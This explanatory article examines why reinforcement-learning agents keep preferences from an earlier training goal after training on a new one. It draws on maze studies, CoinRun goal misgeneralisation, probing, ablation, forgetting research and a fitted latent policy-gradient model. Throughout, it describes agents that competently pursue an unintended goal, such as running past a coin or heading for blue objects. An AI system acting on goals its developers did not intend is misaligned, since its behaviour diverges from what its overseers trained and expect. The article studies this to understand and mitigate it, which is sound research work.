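# Why trained agents keep features from an earlier goal after the goal changes

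## What it means for a feature to outlast the goal it was learned for

Developers often train an agent on one task and then continue training it on another. The second round changes what earns reward but starts from the network the first round produced, so responses that mattered only for the first task can remain in the finished agent.

Suppose an agent moves through small computer-generated mazes. For its first three million training steps, it earns reward by reaching a blue diamond. For the next three million, the mazes contain only red crosses, and it earns reward by reaching one. If a researcher then puts the agent in a maze with a blue ring, it may well head for the ring, even though it has never been rewarded for reaching a ring and has not been rewarded for reaching anything blue in the last three million steps. Brown and Young (2026) trained an agent on this pair of goals in *Understanding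 Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. The agent kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses.

A training stage is a period of training with one fixed objective, and a pipeline is a sequence of stages. Retention means that an effect of an earlier stage remains after later training no longer rewards it. Brown and Young measured retention in their agents' choices, but did not determine how the network turns a picture of the maze into a choice.

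### The agent and its training

The maze agents learn by reinforcement learning. After each move, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the agents learn from this alone, without examples of correct routes. In Brown and Young's mazes, reaching the goal object gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, and every other move gives -0.1, so short routes score best. A policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action (here up, down, left and right) based on what the agent observes.

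Policy-gradient training adjusts the policy by trial and error. The agent acts, the algorithm compares the reward that followed with the reward it had predicted, and actions that turned out better than predicted become more probable. In its simplest form the update is

Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers in the network; π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s; A is the amount by which the outcome beat the prediction; and α is a small step size. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction to change each weight to make the action more likely. Brown and Young used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common variant that also limits how far one update can shift the policy. Both methods update the weights using only situations that the agent meets during the current stage.

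The policy is a convolutional network, a design suited to images. Its first layers slide small filters across the picture to detect where simple patterns occur, and later layers combine those patterns. The numbers a layer produces for a given picture are its activations, which change with every picture, while the weights change only in training. Brown and Young's network has three convolutional layers, then a layer of 512 units that combines all the filters' results into a compact summary of the maze. Two small outputs are computed from this summary. One gives the probabilities of the four moves. The other, the value function or critic, predicts future reward, and training uses that prediction. The network has 4.8 million weights, about 98 per cent of them in the connections into the 512-unit layer.

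A feature is a property of the input, such as "blue" or "cross-shaped", that a network encodes in its activations. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) use the word only for units of representation that can't be broken down further. By that definition, "blue" may not be a feature in a given network. A feature also need not correspond to a single neuron, since networks often spread one feature over many neurons and use one neuron for several features.

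### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The update rule strengthens whatever led to reward and does not specify a goal, and several quite different habits may have led to that reward equally well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed the consequence in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In their training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then moved it to random places, the agent still cleared the obstacles competently, but it ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

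This is goal misgeneralisation. In situations of a kind not seen in training (out of distribution), an agent keeps its capabilities but acts as if it were maximising some reward other than the intended one. An agent that ran into the enemies would be showing a failure of capability instead. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents went for the coin far more often, because reaching the coin and reaching the end no longer always earned the same reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a related remedy, which selects training levels by how far the agent falls short of the best achievable score, and finds it more robust than ordinary randomised training in small grid worlds.

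The CoinRun agent learned its unintended goal within a single training stage, from something that happened to accompany the coin. The maze agent goes toward blue objects because reaching them was its intended goal in the first stage. More varied levels in that stage would not have prevented this behavior.

### Decodable, used, valued

Saying that an agent "still has" the feature blue can mean that a probe can read it, that the network's output depends on it, or that the agent goes after blue things. These are separate claims that need different kinds of tests.

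A feature is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. A probe is a small separate model, usually linear. Researchers record a layer's activations h for many pictures, label each picture by whether it contains a blue object, and fit numbers w and b so that the score w·h + b separates the two groups. If the score also separates new pictures, the information is present in that layer. Bereska and Gavves stress that a probe shows what a network encodes, but not whether the network uses it.

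Machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained network forget selected data, gives an example of that gap. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares seven unlearning methods on a small image classifier. After several of them, the network never labeled a picture from the forgotten class correctly, but a linear probe could still identify the class from the internal activations. Zero accuracy doesn't quite prove that the network has stopped using the class information, because it could be using that information to avoid the correct label. In the maze, the color information would be present but completely unused if the 512 units responded differently to blue and red, and the weights from those units to the four moves canceled the difference.

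A network uses a feature if its output depends on that feature, and showing this requires an intervention. Ablation removes or neutralises part of the network, for instance by setting some activations to zero or to their average, to see which behaviour suffers. *Understanding RL Vision*, an article in the online journal Distill, describes an agent that was trained on CoinRun and had an internal feature that responded to buzzsaws. Editing the weights to blind the agent to this feature raised failures due to buzzsaws from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while failures due to enemies hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws themselves invisible raised the figure to 32.20%, so the network had other ways of detecting them.

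Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another, whereas ablation deletes them. In Bereska and Gavves's example, a researcher stores a language model's activations as it processes "Colosseum in Rome", then copies one of them into a run on "Eiffel Tower in Paris". If the model's answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched component carries location information that affects the output. In the maze, one could copy activations from a run with a blue ring into a run with a black one and check whether the agent's route changes.

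An agent values a feature if it pursues objects that have that feature. "Values" here describes only the agent's choices and doesn't imply that it wants or experiences anything. Brown and Young measured this by running each agent through 100 mazes for every pair of objects and counting how often it reached each object first.

An agent can use a feature without valuing it. The CoinRun agent depends on seeing buzzsaws but never seeks them out. Maze walls are a clearer example, because avoiding buzzsaws could count as valuing them negatively. The walls in Brown and Young's mazes are black, so an agent has to detect black to find its way. Yet black attracted agents less than any other feature, even among agents whose goal object had been black.

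An agent that pursues something must use information about it, and that information must be somewhere in the agent's activations, though perhaps not in a form that a linear probe can read. But an agent can represent information without using it, and can use it without pursuing what it describes. *Understanding RL Vision* identifies a feature that detects coins in CoinRun, and shows that coins contribute to the value function's estimate of success. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a slightly different version of the game, and those agents ran past coins, even though the feature evidence alone would suggest that CoinRun agents go after them.

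### Why retention is surprising

When a neural network trains on a second task, its performance on the first can fall sharply. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) traces its discovery to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990. The usual intuition is that the second task's updates interfere with the first by changing weights the first task relied on. If so, three million steps of training on red crosses should have erased the agent's attraction to blue.

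Part of the answer is that a network's output can show more forgetting than its internal representations do. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), Davari and colleagues used linear probes in 2022 to argue that representations partly survive even when accuracy on the old task collapses. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) cites similar evidence that accuracy measured at the final classifier can overstate the damage to earlier layers. These features survive in the sense that they can still be decoded, but the blue-seeking agent shows a stronger form of survival.

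In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences from an artificial grammar, then on sequences that left out some of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed almost intact for orders of magnitude more training steps before slowly drifting. During that interval, the models still used what they had learned about a missing rule to interpret it when it appeared in their input.

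The fast half of that result may not carry over to the maze. A next-symbol predictor's probabilities must sum to one, so whatever makes the surviving rules more likely makes the missing ones less likely, even without an explicit penalty. Training in a maze without blue objects puts no such pressure on the agent's response to blue. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* summarises a theoretical result that supports this distinction. In a simple model with independent features, forgetting occurs when a feature from the first task reappears in the second with a strong signal but no bearing on the right answer. Blue never reappears in the red-cross stage, so that stage does not meet this condition.

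### Why a feature stays, and how the network stores it

One possible explanation for why training leaves an old feature in place is *no corrective pressure*, meaning that later training produces no gradient that would remove the feature. For example, an agent that meets no blue objects while it learns to reach red crosses never loses reward for approaching blue objects.

A second explanation, *reuse*, is that the old feature stays because it also helps with the new goal. Filters that made a diamond stand out from the walls might do the same for a cross, in which case the second stage would strengthen them.

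The *reduced plasticity* explanation is that earlier training has left the network less able to learn replacement features. It learns new responses only weakly, so the old ones continue to control its behaviour even where the new reward favours something else.

Brown and Young's paper offers some support for each explanation. In the simplified mathematical model they fitted to their agents' choices, training on a single goal object moves the agent's values only along a direction set by that object's features, much as the first explanation requires. They also relate their findings to earlier work on lost plasticity and on networks that reuse low-level representations in a new task. The agents' choices alone are not enough to distinguish among the three explanations.

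How the network stores the feature is a different question. In a *shared representation*, the same internal directions or units serve both the old and the new goal, so damaging them should impair the agent's pursuit of both blue and red crosses. In a *separate pathway*, the old goal has units or weights that the new goal does not need, so removing them should end the attraction to blue without making the agent worse at reaching red crosses.

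The two questions are distinct, though easy to confuse. A feature that helps with both goals is shared between them, but a network can also share machinery between goals without the old feature helping with the new one. Suppose the network has one general route from "object over there" to "walk towards it", and separate detectors for blue, diamonds and crosses all feed into it. The second stage uses the route and the cross detector. The link from the blue detector survives because nothing in that stage disturbs it, so the feature is retained through lack of corrective pressure even though much of the machinery is shared. Reduced plasticity is compatible with either shared or separate machinery.

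The two questions also need different experiments. Ablating units in the finished agent gives evidence about how the feature is stored, but little about why training preserved those units. Finding the cause requires changing the training, for example by adding blue objects to the second stage that take up the agent's time and give no reward.

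## Behaviour of agents trained on two goals in turn

Brown and Young compared the choices of 108 agents, including the one that kept heading for blue objects. Twelve had a single goal and 96 had two in turn, so the comparison can show whether the blue-seeking agent is typical.

### The mazes and the agents

Each maze is an 8 × 8 grid. Every cell has a 0.2 probability of being a wall, and the generator discards layouts with unreachable open cells. The agent and the goal object start in random open cells. Each training episode uses a new layout, so memorising routes does not help. An episode ends after 200 moves if the agent has not reached the goal.

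The goal objects come in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus sign and ring), which makes 12 combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each combination for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image, so blue goals would have repeated the red results. The two goals have nothing in common in 48 of the 96 two-stage pipelines, share either a colour or a shape in 40, and are the same in 8.

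Another 190 pipelines include a distractor, an object that appears in the maze but has no effect on reward. These bring the total to 298 agents, all of which Brown and Young used to fit their mathematical model. Their findings about retention come from the 108 agents trained without distractors. These agents never had to learn to walk past one object to reach another.

At test time, each agent faced two objects at once. Brown and Young added a colour (green) and two shapes (a filled circle and a hollow diamond) that none of the 108 agents had encountered, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Over the 100 episodes with each pair, they also counted how often the agent ran out of moves before reaching either object. The agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, so they might have wandered erratically or pursued whatever most resembled their latest goal.

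### Turning choices into scores

To summarise 27,600 test episodes per agent, Brown and Young gave each object a score using the Elo system, which is best known for rating chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 100 points predicts that the agent will pick A 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%. Brown and Young treated reaching neither object as another option and fixed its score at zero. The agent therefore tends to reach an object with a positive score rather than let the episode run out. Most objects scored below zero, so the typical agent ignored most of the objects it met.

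Scores of this kind can describe an agent only if its choices are consistent. If an agent usually picks a blue ring over a red plus sign, and a red plus sign over a black cross, its scores imply that it will also usually pick the blue ring over the black cross, by a margin that the first two results determine. No set of scores could describe an agent that usually picked the black cross over the blue ring instead. To test for consistency, Brown and Young split each agent's 276 pairs into four groups, fitted the scores to three of them, and predicted which object the agent would favour in each pair of the fourth. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, against about 50% for guessing. That average includes the agents trained with distractors but excludes near-ties, where the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. Leaving these out makes the test somewhat easier.

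An agent's choices therefore follow a fairly stable ranking, even among objects it never saw in training. The test compares each agent only with itself, so it can't show whether a second agent with the same training would have the same ranking. It also doesn't show that the network contains anything like a list of values, because a network that steered towards whichever object produced the strongest response in its filters would also make consistent choices.

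Brown and Young scored each feature by averaging the scores of all objects with that feature. The score for blue is the mean over blue objects of all six shapes, and the score for cross is the mean over crosses of all four colours. This average can hide where a preference comes from, because an agent that chased blue diamonds and no other blue objects would still get a raised score for blue.

### Old features, shared features and new ones

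The one-stage agents, which were trained on a single goal, tended to generalise more by shape than by colour. Cross was the strongest feature and black was the weakest. The balance between shape and colour also depended on the goal. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Training on one feature could also raise or lower the score of a feature that the goal did not have, which Brown and Young call *feature confusion*.

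Controls are essential because feature confusion means that a high score for blue after training on blue diamonds and then red crosses might be a side effect of training on red crosses. The agent trained only on red crosses is one control, but it had half as much training in total. Brown and Young made a better-matched comparison across all the pipelines. For each feature that appeared only in the first goal, they compared agents whose pipelines were the same except that some had a different feature in its place. For example, one can compare the score for blue in an agent trained on blue rings and then red crosses with the score for blue in an agent trained on black rings and then red crosses. Both agents trained for 6 million steps, started with a ring and finished on the same goal. Features from the first goal scored much higher in the agents trained on them than in the controls, whether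 or not the two goals shared another feature.

This comparison shows that the first stage has a lasting effect, but not that the effect kept its full strength during the second stage. The control agents never had blue as a goal, so the score for blue could have fallen a long way in that stage and still ended above theirs.

A feature ended up with a higher score when it appeared in both goals than when it appeared only in the second. However, agents in the second group, the control, had been rewarded for approaching the feature over only 3 million steps instead of 6 million, so longer practice alone may explain the difference.

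Agents developed a weaker preference for the second goal's other feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses preferred crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone, even though cross is the feature that agents otherwise pick up most strongly. Across the two-stage pipelines, Brown and Young compared the new feature's score when the goals shared their other feature with its score when they did not. Both groups had been through a full first stage, so if earlier training had simply made the networks worse at learning, it should have held both groups back. The groups differed in whether the old preference already led the agent to the new goal.

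The training curves fit this interpretation. Reward often fell sharply when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some pipelines it did not fall, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. For example, an agent that walks to red crosses because they are red already gets most of the available reward, so further training is unlikely to teach it much about crosses.

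This also explains why the order of the goals can matter. Brown and Young compared pipelines that used the same two goals in opposite orders, such as red diamonds then red crosses versus red crosses then red diamonds. No second stage used blue, so both goals had to be red or black. The design therefore allows 28 such pairs, of which 16 share a feature. When the goals shared a feature, the score for cross was often much lower if crosses came second.

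When the goals had nothing in common, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order. A feature from the first goal ended up with roughly the same score as it would have had in the second. If 3 million steps on a new goal had eroded the old preference, features from the more recent goal should have scored clearly higher. The averages could hide some decay if networks also learn a second goal more weakly than a first, but they make it unlikely that the latest goal replaces the earlier one. Brown and Young's mathematical model supports the same conclusion, since it predicts the agents' preferences almost as well when it ignores the order of the stages. Agents whose goals had covered more distinct features also tended to pursue a wider range of objects.

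### One seed per pipeline

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one random seed. They used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages, and they did not examine the networks' internals. They argue that the many combinations of colour and shape partly make up for the lack of repeated runs. The strength of that argument depends on how much agents with identical training differ.

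Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this for agents with a single goal. They started from a result by Langosco and colleagues, whose agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then generally chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that shrinking the images fed to the network had made the line invisible about half the time and the gem invisible about a fifth of the time. They rebuilt the task with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends and pure colours, which cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes.

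The researchers could then train more than 1,000 agents, usually in groups of 100 that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Each agent ran 1,000 test mazes for each pair of objects. An agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated reaching one object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

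Most agents trained on the yellow line chose the yellow gem over a red line, as in the original study. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. The line's colour mattered because a computer stores yellow as a mixture of red and green, so a network can find a yellow line through either colour channel. Chance seems to decide which channel it relies on. In mazes with plain black backgrounds, roughly half the agents chose a red line over a green one, and the rest chose the green. This choice accounted for a little over half of the variation (R² = 0.56) in whether agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so much of their apparent preference for shape was a preference for a colour channel.

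Colour channels don't fully explain why agents trained on the same goal differ in their preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line, which was visible in only one channel, and expected them to share a preference. Given a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not say why. Brown and Young's red and blue also use one channel each, so their choice of colours does not guarantee that agents trained from different seeds will agree. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, a single outlier strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

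A single agent, including the one trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses, could therefore be unusual. Averages are more reliable, but they come from fewer independent runs than the number of agents suggests. The 32 two-stage agents whose first goal included blue started as copies of only four first-stage networks. If one of those networks picked up an odd preference by chance, all eight of its copies started the second stage with it. Similarly, only three first-stage networks were trained on crosses, so the evidence that cross is the strongest feature is weak.

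The persistence of old features is harder to attribute to chance, because the comparison covers all the colours and shapes used as goals, and chance quirks would have to favour the old feature repeatedly. Repeating the training with different seeds would show how much the effect varies between agents. Nearly every agent might keep a moderate attraction to blue, or most might lose it while a few keep a very strong one, and these two cases would need different explanations. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's study can't distinguish between them because its agents had only one goal each.

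### Agents that lose old skills

Other reinforcement-learning agents quickly forget what they learned earlier. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) further trained agents on tasks whose later parts they already knew. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object to a target, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The agent had already mastered the last two steps, but it had to complete the first two before it could reach them. While it was learning the first two, its success at the last two collapsed. It then relearned them slowly, and overall did about as badly as an agent trained from scratch.

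The same thing happened in two video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on the rooms from Room 7 onwards then had to play from the beginning. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably during the roughly 20 million steps before it reached that room again, and never returned to its earlier level. In the dungeon game NetHack, a network that had learned to imitate an expert program scored 5,218 points. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score to 647, below the 776 of a network trained from scratch. Fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the original network's action probabilities instead raised the score to 10,588, so the old skills were useful for the new task.

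These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the idea that old features survive because nothing corrects them. The robot met no bolts while learning to hammer, just as the maze agent met no blue objects while learning to reach red crosses, yet the robot lost its skill with bolts. Interference, the usual explanation of catastrophic forgetting, can therefore damage an old response even in situations the agent no longer encounters.

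Wołczyk and colleagues show how this works with an agent that has only two adjustable numbers. It lives on a line, where it must walk right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It observes o = −c on the way out and o = c on the way back, and its probability of stepping right is

P(right) = σ(w·o + b)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with large negative numbers close to 0 and large positive ones close to 1. The agent first learns only the return trip, so w·c + b has to be negative. It can get there in two ways:

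- If it relies on a negative w, the sign of the observation does the work. On the outward trip w·(−c) is positive, so the agent already walks right, and training has little to change.
- If it relies on a negative b, it walks left whatever it observes. Training on the outward trip then has to raise b, which spoils the return trip before the agent ever gets to practise it.

When the researchers made c smaller, the agent relied more on b and forgot more. It also forgot more when the apple was further away, because it spent longer on the outward trip before it could practise the return. In this example both solutions produce correct behaviour at the end of the first stage, so one can only tell which will survive the second stage by examining the weights.

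Two variations on the robot task narrow down when forgetting occurs. When the familiar jobs came first in the sequence, the agent practised them from the start and did not forget them. In the other variation, the new jobs were copies of the familiar ones with a constant added to every observation. A constant of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 and 10 caused total forgetting.

### How retention and forgetting can both occur

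One difference between the two sets of experiments is how much the new training practises the old behaviour. An agent learning to reach red crosses keeps practising route-finding, so only the link from blue to that ability has to survive without practice. An agent learning to hammer gets much less practice at pulling out bolts. During fine-tuning, the agents in Montezuma's Revenge got worse at Room 7 but kept a general ability to explore, and they quickly found their way out of the first room, which they had never seen in their earlier training.

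The measurements also differ. Brown and Young measured a tendency, so an agent whose preference for blue rings had weakened would count as having kept some of its attraction to blue if it still reached them more often than the alternative. A robot has to make a long series of accurate movements, and a few bad ones can ruin the attempt. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the robot's success rate at pushing an object around a wall was already zero, but its network still gave high probabilities to some of the correct movements. By 500,000 steps those probabilities had collapsed too. A measure more sensitive than success rate would therefore have found partial retention early on, before the skill was lost.

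A model can also score zero on an old skill that it can still perform when given a cue. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) tested language models on an old skill as they learned a new one. Their success on the old skill soon fell to zero when they received only the request. Long after that, they still succeeded in 37% to 83% of cases, depending on the training method, when they also received the right cue for the skill.

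*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that how much a model forgets depends on how far training moves its policy. In language models and robot models, more forgetting went with a larger KL divergence, a measure of the distance between the old and new policies' output probabilities, on the new task. On-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own current attempts, tended to find solutions close to the starting policy. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, could end up much further away. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a matching contrast in language models, where reinforcement learning improved the target task without noticeable losses on others.

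This could help explain the maze results. PPO is an on-policy method, and an agent that can already navigate to objects may need only a small change to pursue a new one. Brown and Young did not measure how much their policies changed, so this is a guess.

On-policy training does not prevent forgetting by itself. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained large robot models on a series of tasks. On one set, average success rose by 24.3 percentage points to 81.2%, and measured forgetting was only 0.3 points. They credit on-policy learning, a large pretrained model and low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Removing any one of these significantly increased forgetting. Unlike the maze agents, their models also receive a written instruction that identifies the task, so they can respond to old and new tasks differently.

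Small agents without these advantages can forget a lot. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) trained agents on successive versions of HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. Agents trained with PPO kept an average of 39.2% of the performance they had reached on the two earlier versions. Agents trained with SAC, which also reuses stored experience from earlier policies, kept 34.4%. On a simpler pole-balancing task, comparable agents kept their performance on one earlier version but lost much of it on another.

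In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that process images and text. Attempts at a new task that earned the same reward differed widely in how far they departed from the policy learned on the previous task, and the size of the departure correlated strongly with forgetting. A reward that checks only whether the model succeeded does not favour the attempts that would preserve more of its earlier behaviour.

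Task similarity predicts forgetting less reliably than the shifted robot observations might suggest. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis completed in 2023, Graham (2026) trained simple agents to find short paths through networks of connected points. She found large variation in forgetting but no statistically significant effect of task similarity on its own. Her agents stored a separate number for every combination of situation and action, so training could change only the entries for situations they visited. They could forget by overwriting those entries, but not through changes to weights shared with unvisited situations, which is how the robot lost its skill with bolts.

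Of the three protections against forgetting that Hu and colleagues identify, Brown and Young's agents had only on-policy learning. They were small networks that started from random weights, and the second stage could change every weight. By that comparison, they should have been prone to forgetting. Their lasting attraction to blue must depend more specifically on how updates for reaching red crosses affect the weights that connect blue to movement.

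## Why gradient training can leave old features in place

A gradient update changes a weight only if that weight affects the result on the current training data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic rule as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where θ(t) stands for the weights after t updates, η is the step size, and L is the loss, a measure of the network's errors on its training data. Policy-gradient training climbs towards higher reward instead of descending towards lower loss, but like this rule it uses only data from the current stage. If a small change to some weight would make no difference to L, the gradient for that weight is zero and the weight stays where it was.

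Suppose an agent scored objects by adding up one weight for each feature an object has. The gradient for the blue weight would be zero whenever no blue object was present, so three million steps of training on red crosses would not change it. But in a real network, the filters that respond to blue also process walls and floor, and the layers after them handle every kind of object, so training on red crosses can indirectly change the response to blue. The mathematical model that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents' choices helps to show how well the simple sum describes those agents.

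### The latent policy gradient model

The model replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, matching the total number of colours and shapes in the tests. Brown and Young call these numbers latent variables and the method *latent policy gradients*, because it simulates policy-gradient training on them instead of on the network.

A list φ of ones and zeros describes each object, with a one for every feature it has. In the simplest version of the model, the object's value is

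v = φ · w

so a blue diamond is worth the weight for blue plus the weight for diamond. The probability that the agent reaches the object before time runs out is p = σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). A value of zero gives even odds.

Training in the model raises the quantity

J = p + τ h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term is the probability of reaching the goal. The second term favours some uncertainty, because the entropy h is largest when p is one half. Its strength is set by τ. Without the second term, the goal's value would grow forever, because σ(v) approaches 1 without reaching it.

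The gradient of J follows from the chain rule in three steps:

- When p changes, J changes at the rate 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p). Since p = σ(v), the logarithm equals −v, and the rate simplifies to 1 − τv.
- When v changes, p changes at the rate p(1 − p).
- When w changes, v changes in the direction φ.

Multiplying these together gives

∇J = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · φ

The last factor limits the update to features that the goal has. The factor p(1 − p) affects only the speed of learning. Learning stops when the factor 1 − τv reaches zero, which happens at v = 1/τ, whatever the agent learned before.

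The weights at the end of a stage are therefore

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · w_old) / (φ · φ)] φ

The numerator is the gap between the goal's target value and its current value, and the formula divides that gap among the goal's features. The weights that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a flat surface called a hyperplane. Training projects the current weights onto this hyperplane, which means it moves them to the nearest point on it. A pipeline with several stages projects the weights onto one hyperplane after another, and each projection makes only the changes its own goal requires.

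### Two worked examples

Suppose τ is 0.5, so the target value is 2, and all the weights start at zero. Training on blue diamonds raises their value from 0 to 2 by raising the weights for blue and diamond to 1 each. Red crosses are still worth 0, so training on them raises their value to 2 by raising the weights for red and cross to 1 each. All four weights end at 1, so the agent values blue diamonds as much as it did before the second stage, and red crosses as much as an agent trained only on red crosses does.

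If the first goal is a red diamond, red and diamond rise to 1 each in the first stage, so a red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins. Red and cross split the remaining gap of 1 equally, which leaves red at 1.5, diamond at 1 and cross at 0.5. The shared feature, red, is stronger than it would be after either stage alone, and the new feature, cross, is half as strong as it would have been without the earlier training. Brown and Young found both effects in their agents.

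Reversing the stages gives red 1.5, cross 1 and diamond 0.5, so cross does better when it comes first. When the goals share no feature, the order makes no difference. Both results match the agents' behaviour.

The model reproduces the weak preference for crosses even though its capacity for learning never changes. Reduced plasticity could still contribute to this preference in real agents.

### Similar features

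In the examples, every feature learns at the same speed and none affects any other. To allow for differences in speed and for feature confusion, the full model inserts a 10 × 10 table of numbers S, the saliency matrix, so that v = φ · Sw. The update then moves w in the direction Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. The effect on any other object φ′ is proportional to

φ′ · SSᵀφ

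The table SSᵀ therefore measures how similar features are to the agent. Its diagonal entries act as learning speeds. Cross has the highest at 8.882, followed by ring and plus at about 6.1, blue at 4.838, red at 4.516 and diamond at 3.500, with black far lower at 1.585. The off-diagonal entries describe feature confusion. Diamond and filled circle have a similarity of 1.277, so training on diamonds should make filled circles attractive, even though no agent met one in training. Cross and ring have a similarity of −1.456, so training on crosses should make rings less attractive.

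The fitted value of τ is 0.698. It puts the target value at 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the goal. With these numbers and zero starting weights, the projection formula gives the following feature values:

| Training | Blue | Diamond | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
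| Red diamond, then red cross | −0.08 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 0.36 |

A blue diamond is worth 1.43 after the first stage and 1.30 after the second, so it keeps about 91% of its value. The value drops because cross is slightly negatively similar to both blue and diamond, and red is slightly negatively similar to blue, which together outweigh the positive similarity between red and diamond. The fitted model starts its latent variables at −0.372 instead of zero to represent an untrained agent's slight tendency not to pursue objects. From that starting point, the blue diamond keeps about 82% of its value.

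The model thus predicts that old preferences erode slightly even when the old goal never appears. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the similarities come from agents with one random seed per pipeline. The similarities also describe only how training on one feature changes choices about another, not why. A negative similarity could arise because two features compete for the same units, because an output weight changed, or for some other reason.

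### What happens if the old goal is present

The pressure on the old feature changes if blue diamonds appear in the second stage as objects that earn nothing. The agent then has three possible outcomes: it reaches the goal, reaches the distractor, or reaches neither. If p_g and p_d are the probabilities of the goal and the distractor, and φ_g and φ_d are their features, the gradient becomes

∇J = [1 + τ log((1 − p_g)/p_g)] · p_g · [(1 − p_g) Sᵀφ_g − p_d Sᵀφ_d]

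The new term has a minus sign, so it lowers the value of the distractor's features in proportion to how often the agent goes to the distractor.

In the simple example with τ = 0.5, an agent just trained on blue diamonds would choose the blue diamond 79% of the time and the red cross 11% of the time. The gradient would initially push blue and diamond down almost as hard as it pushed red and cross up. If training follows the gradient in small steps until it vanishes, blue and diamond end at about 0.03 each, compared with 1 each when no blue diamonds appear in the second stage. Red and cross rise to about 1.36, because the agent must prefer them to the distractor as well as to reaching nothing. The downward pressure weakens as the agent stops choosing the blue diamond, so the old features end up close to their untrained value instead of becoming strongly negative.

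This is the mathematical form of the explanation in *no corrective pressure*. Blue survives in the first case and fades in the second, and the only difference is whether pursuing it lowers the agent's reward. If blue remained strong in real agents after a second stage full of useless blue objects, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

Brown and Young have some evidence that the model handles distractors correctly. They fitted it to agents that trained without distractors, then used it to predict the choices of agents that trained with them. The predictions were almost as good as when they fitted the model to every kind of pipeline. However, that result is an average over many combinations of goal and distractor, and it does not separately measure the predictions for old goals that return as distractors.

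### How well the model predicts choices

Brown and Young measured the fit by comparing the observed and predicted shares of the three outcomes in each test (reaching one object, the other or neither). Their loss is the average KL divergence between the observed and predicted shares, so lower is better and zero would be perfect. They also tested simplified versions of the model. The table's middle column gives the loss for each version when fitted to all 298 agents. The last column gives the loss on two-stage agents when the version was fitted only to one-stage agents.

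| Version of the model | All agents | Two-stage agents, predicted from one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| No feature confusion | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

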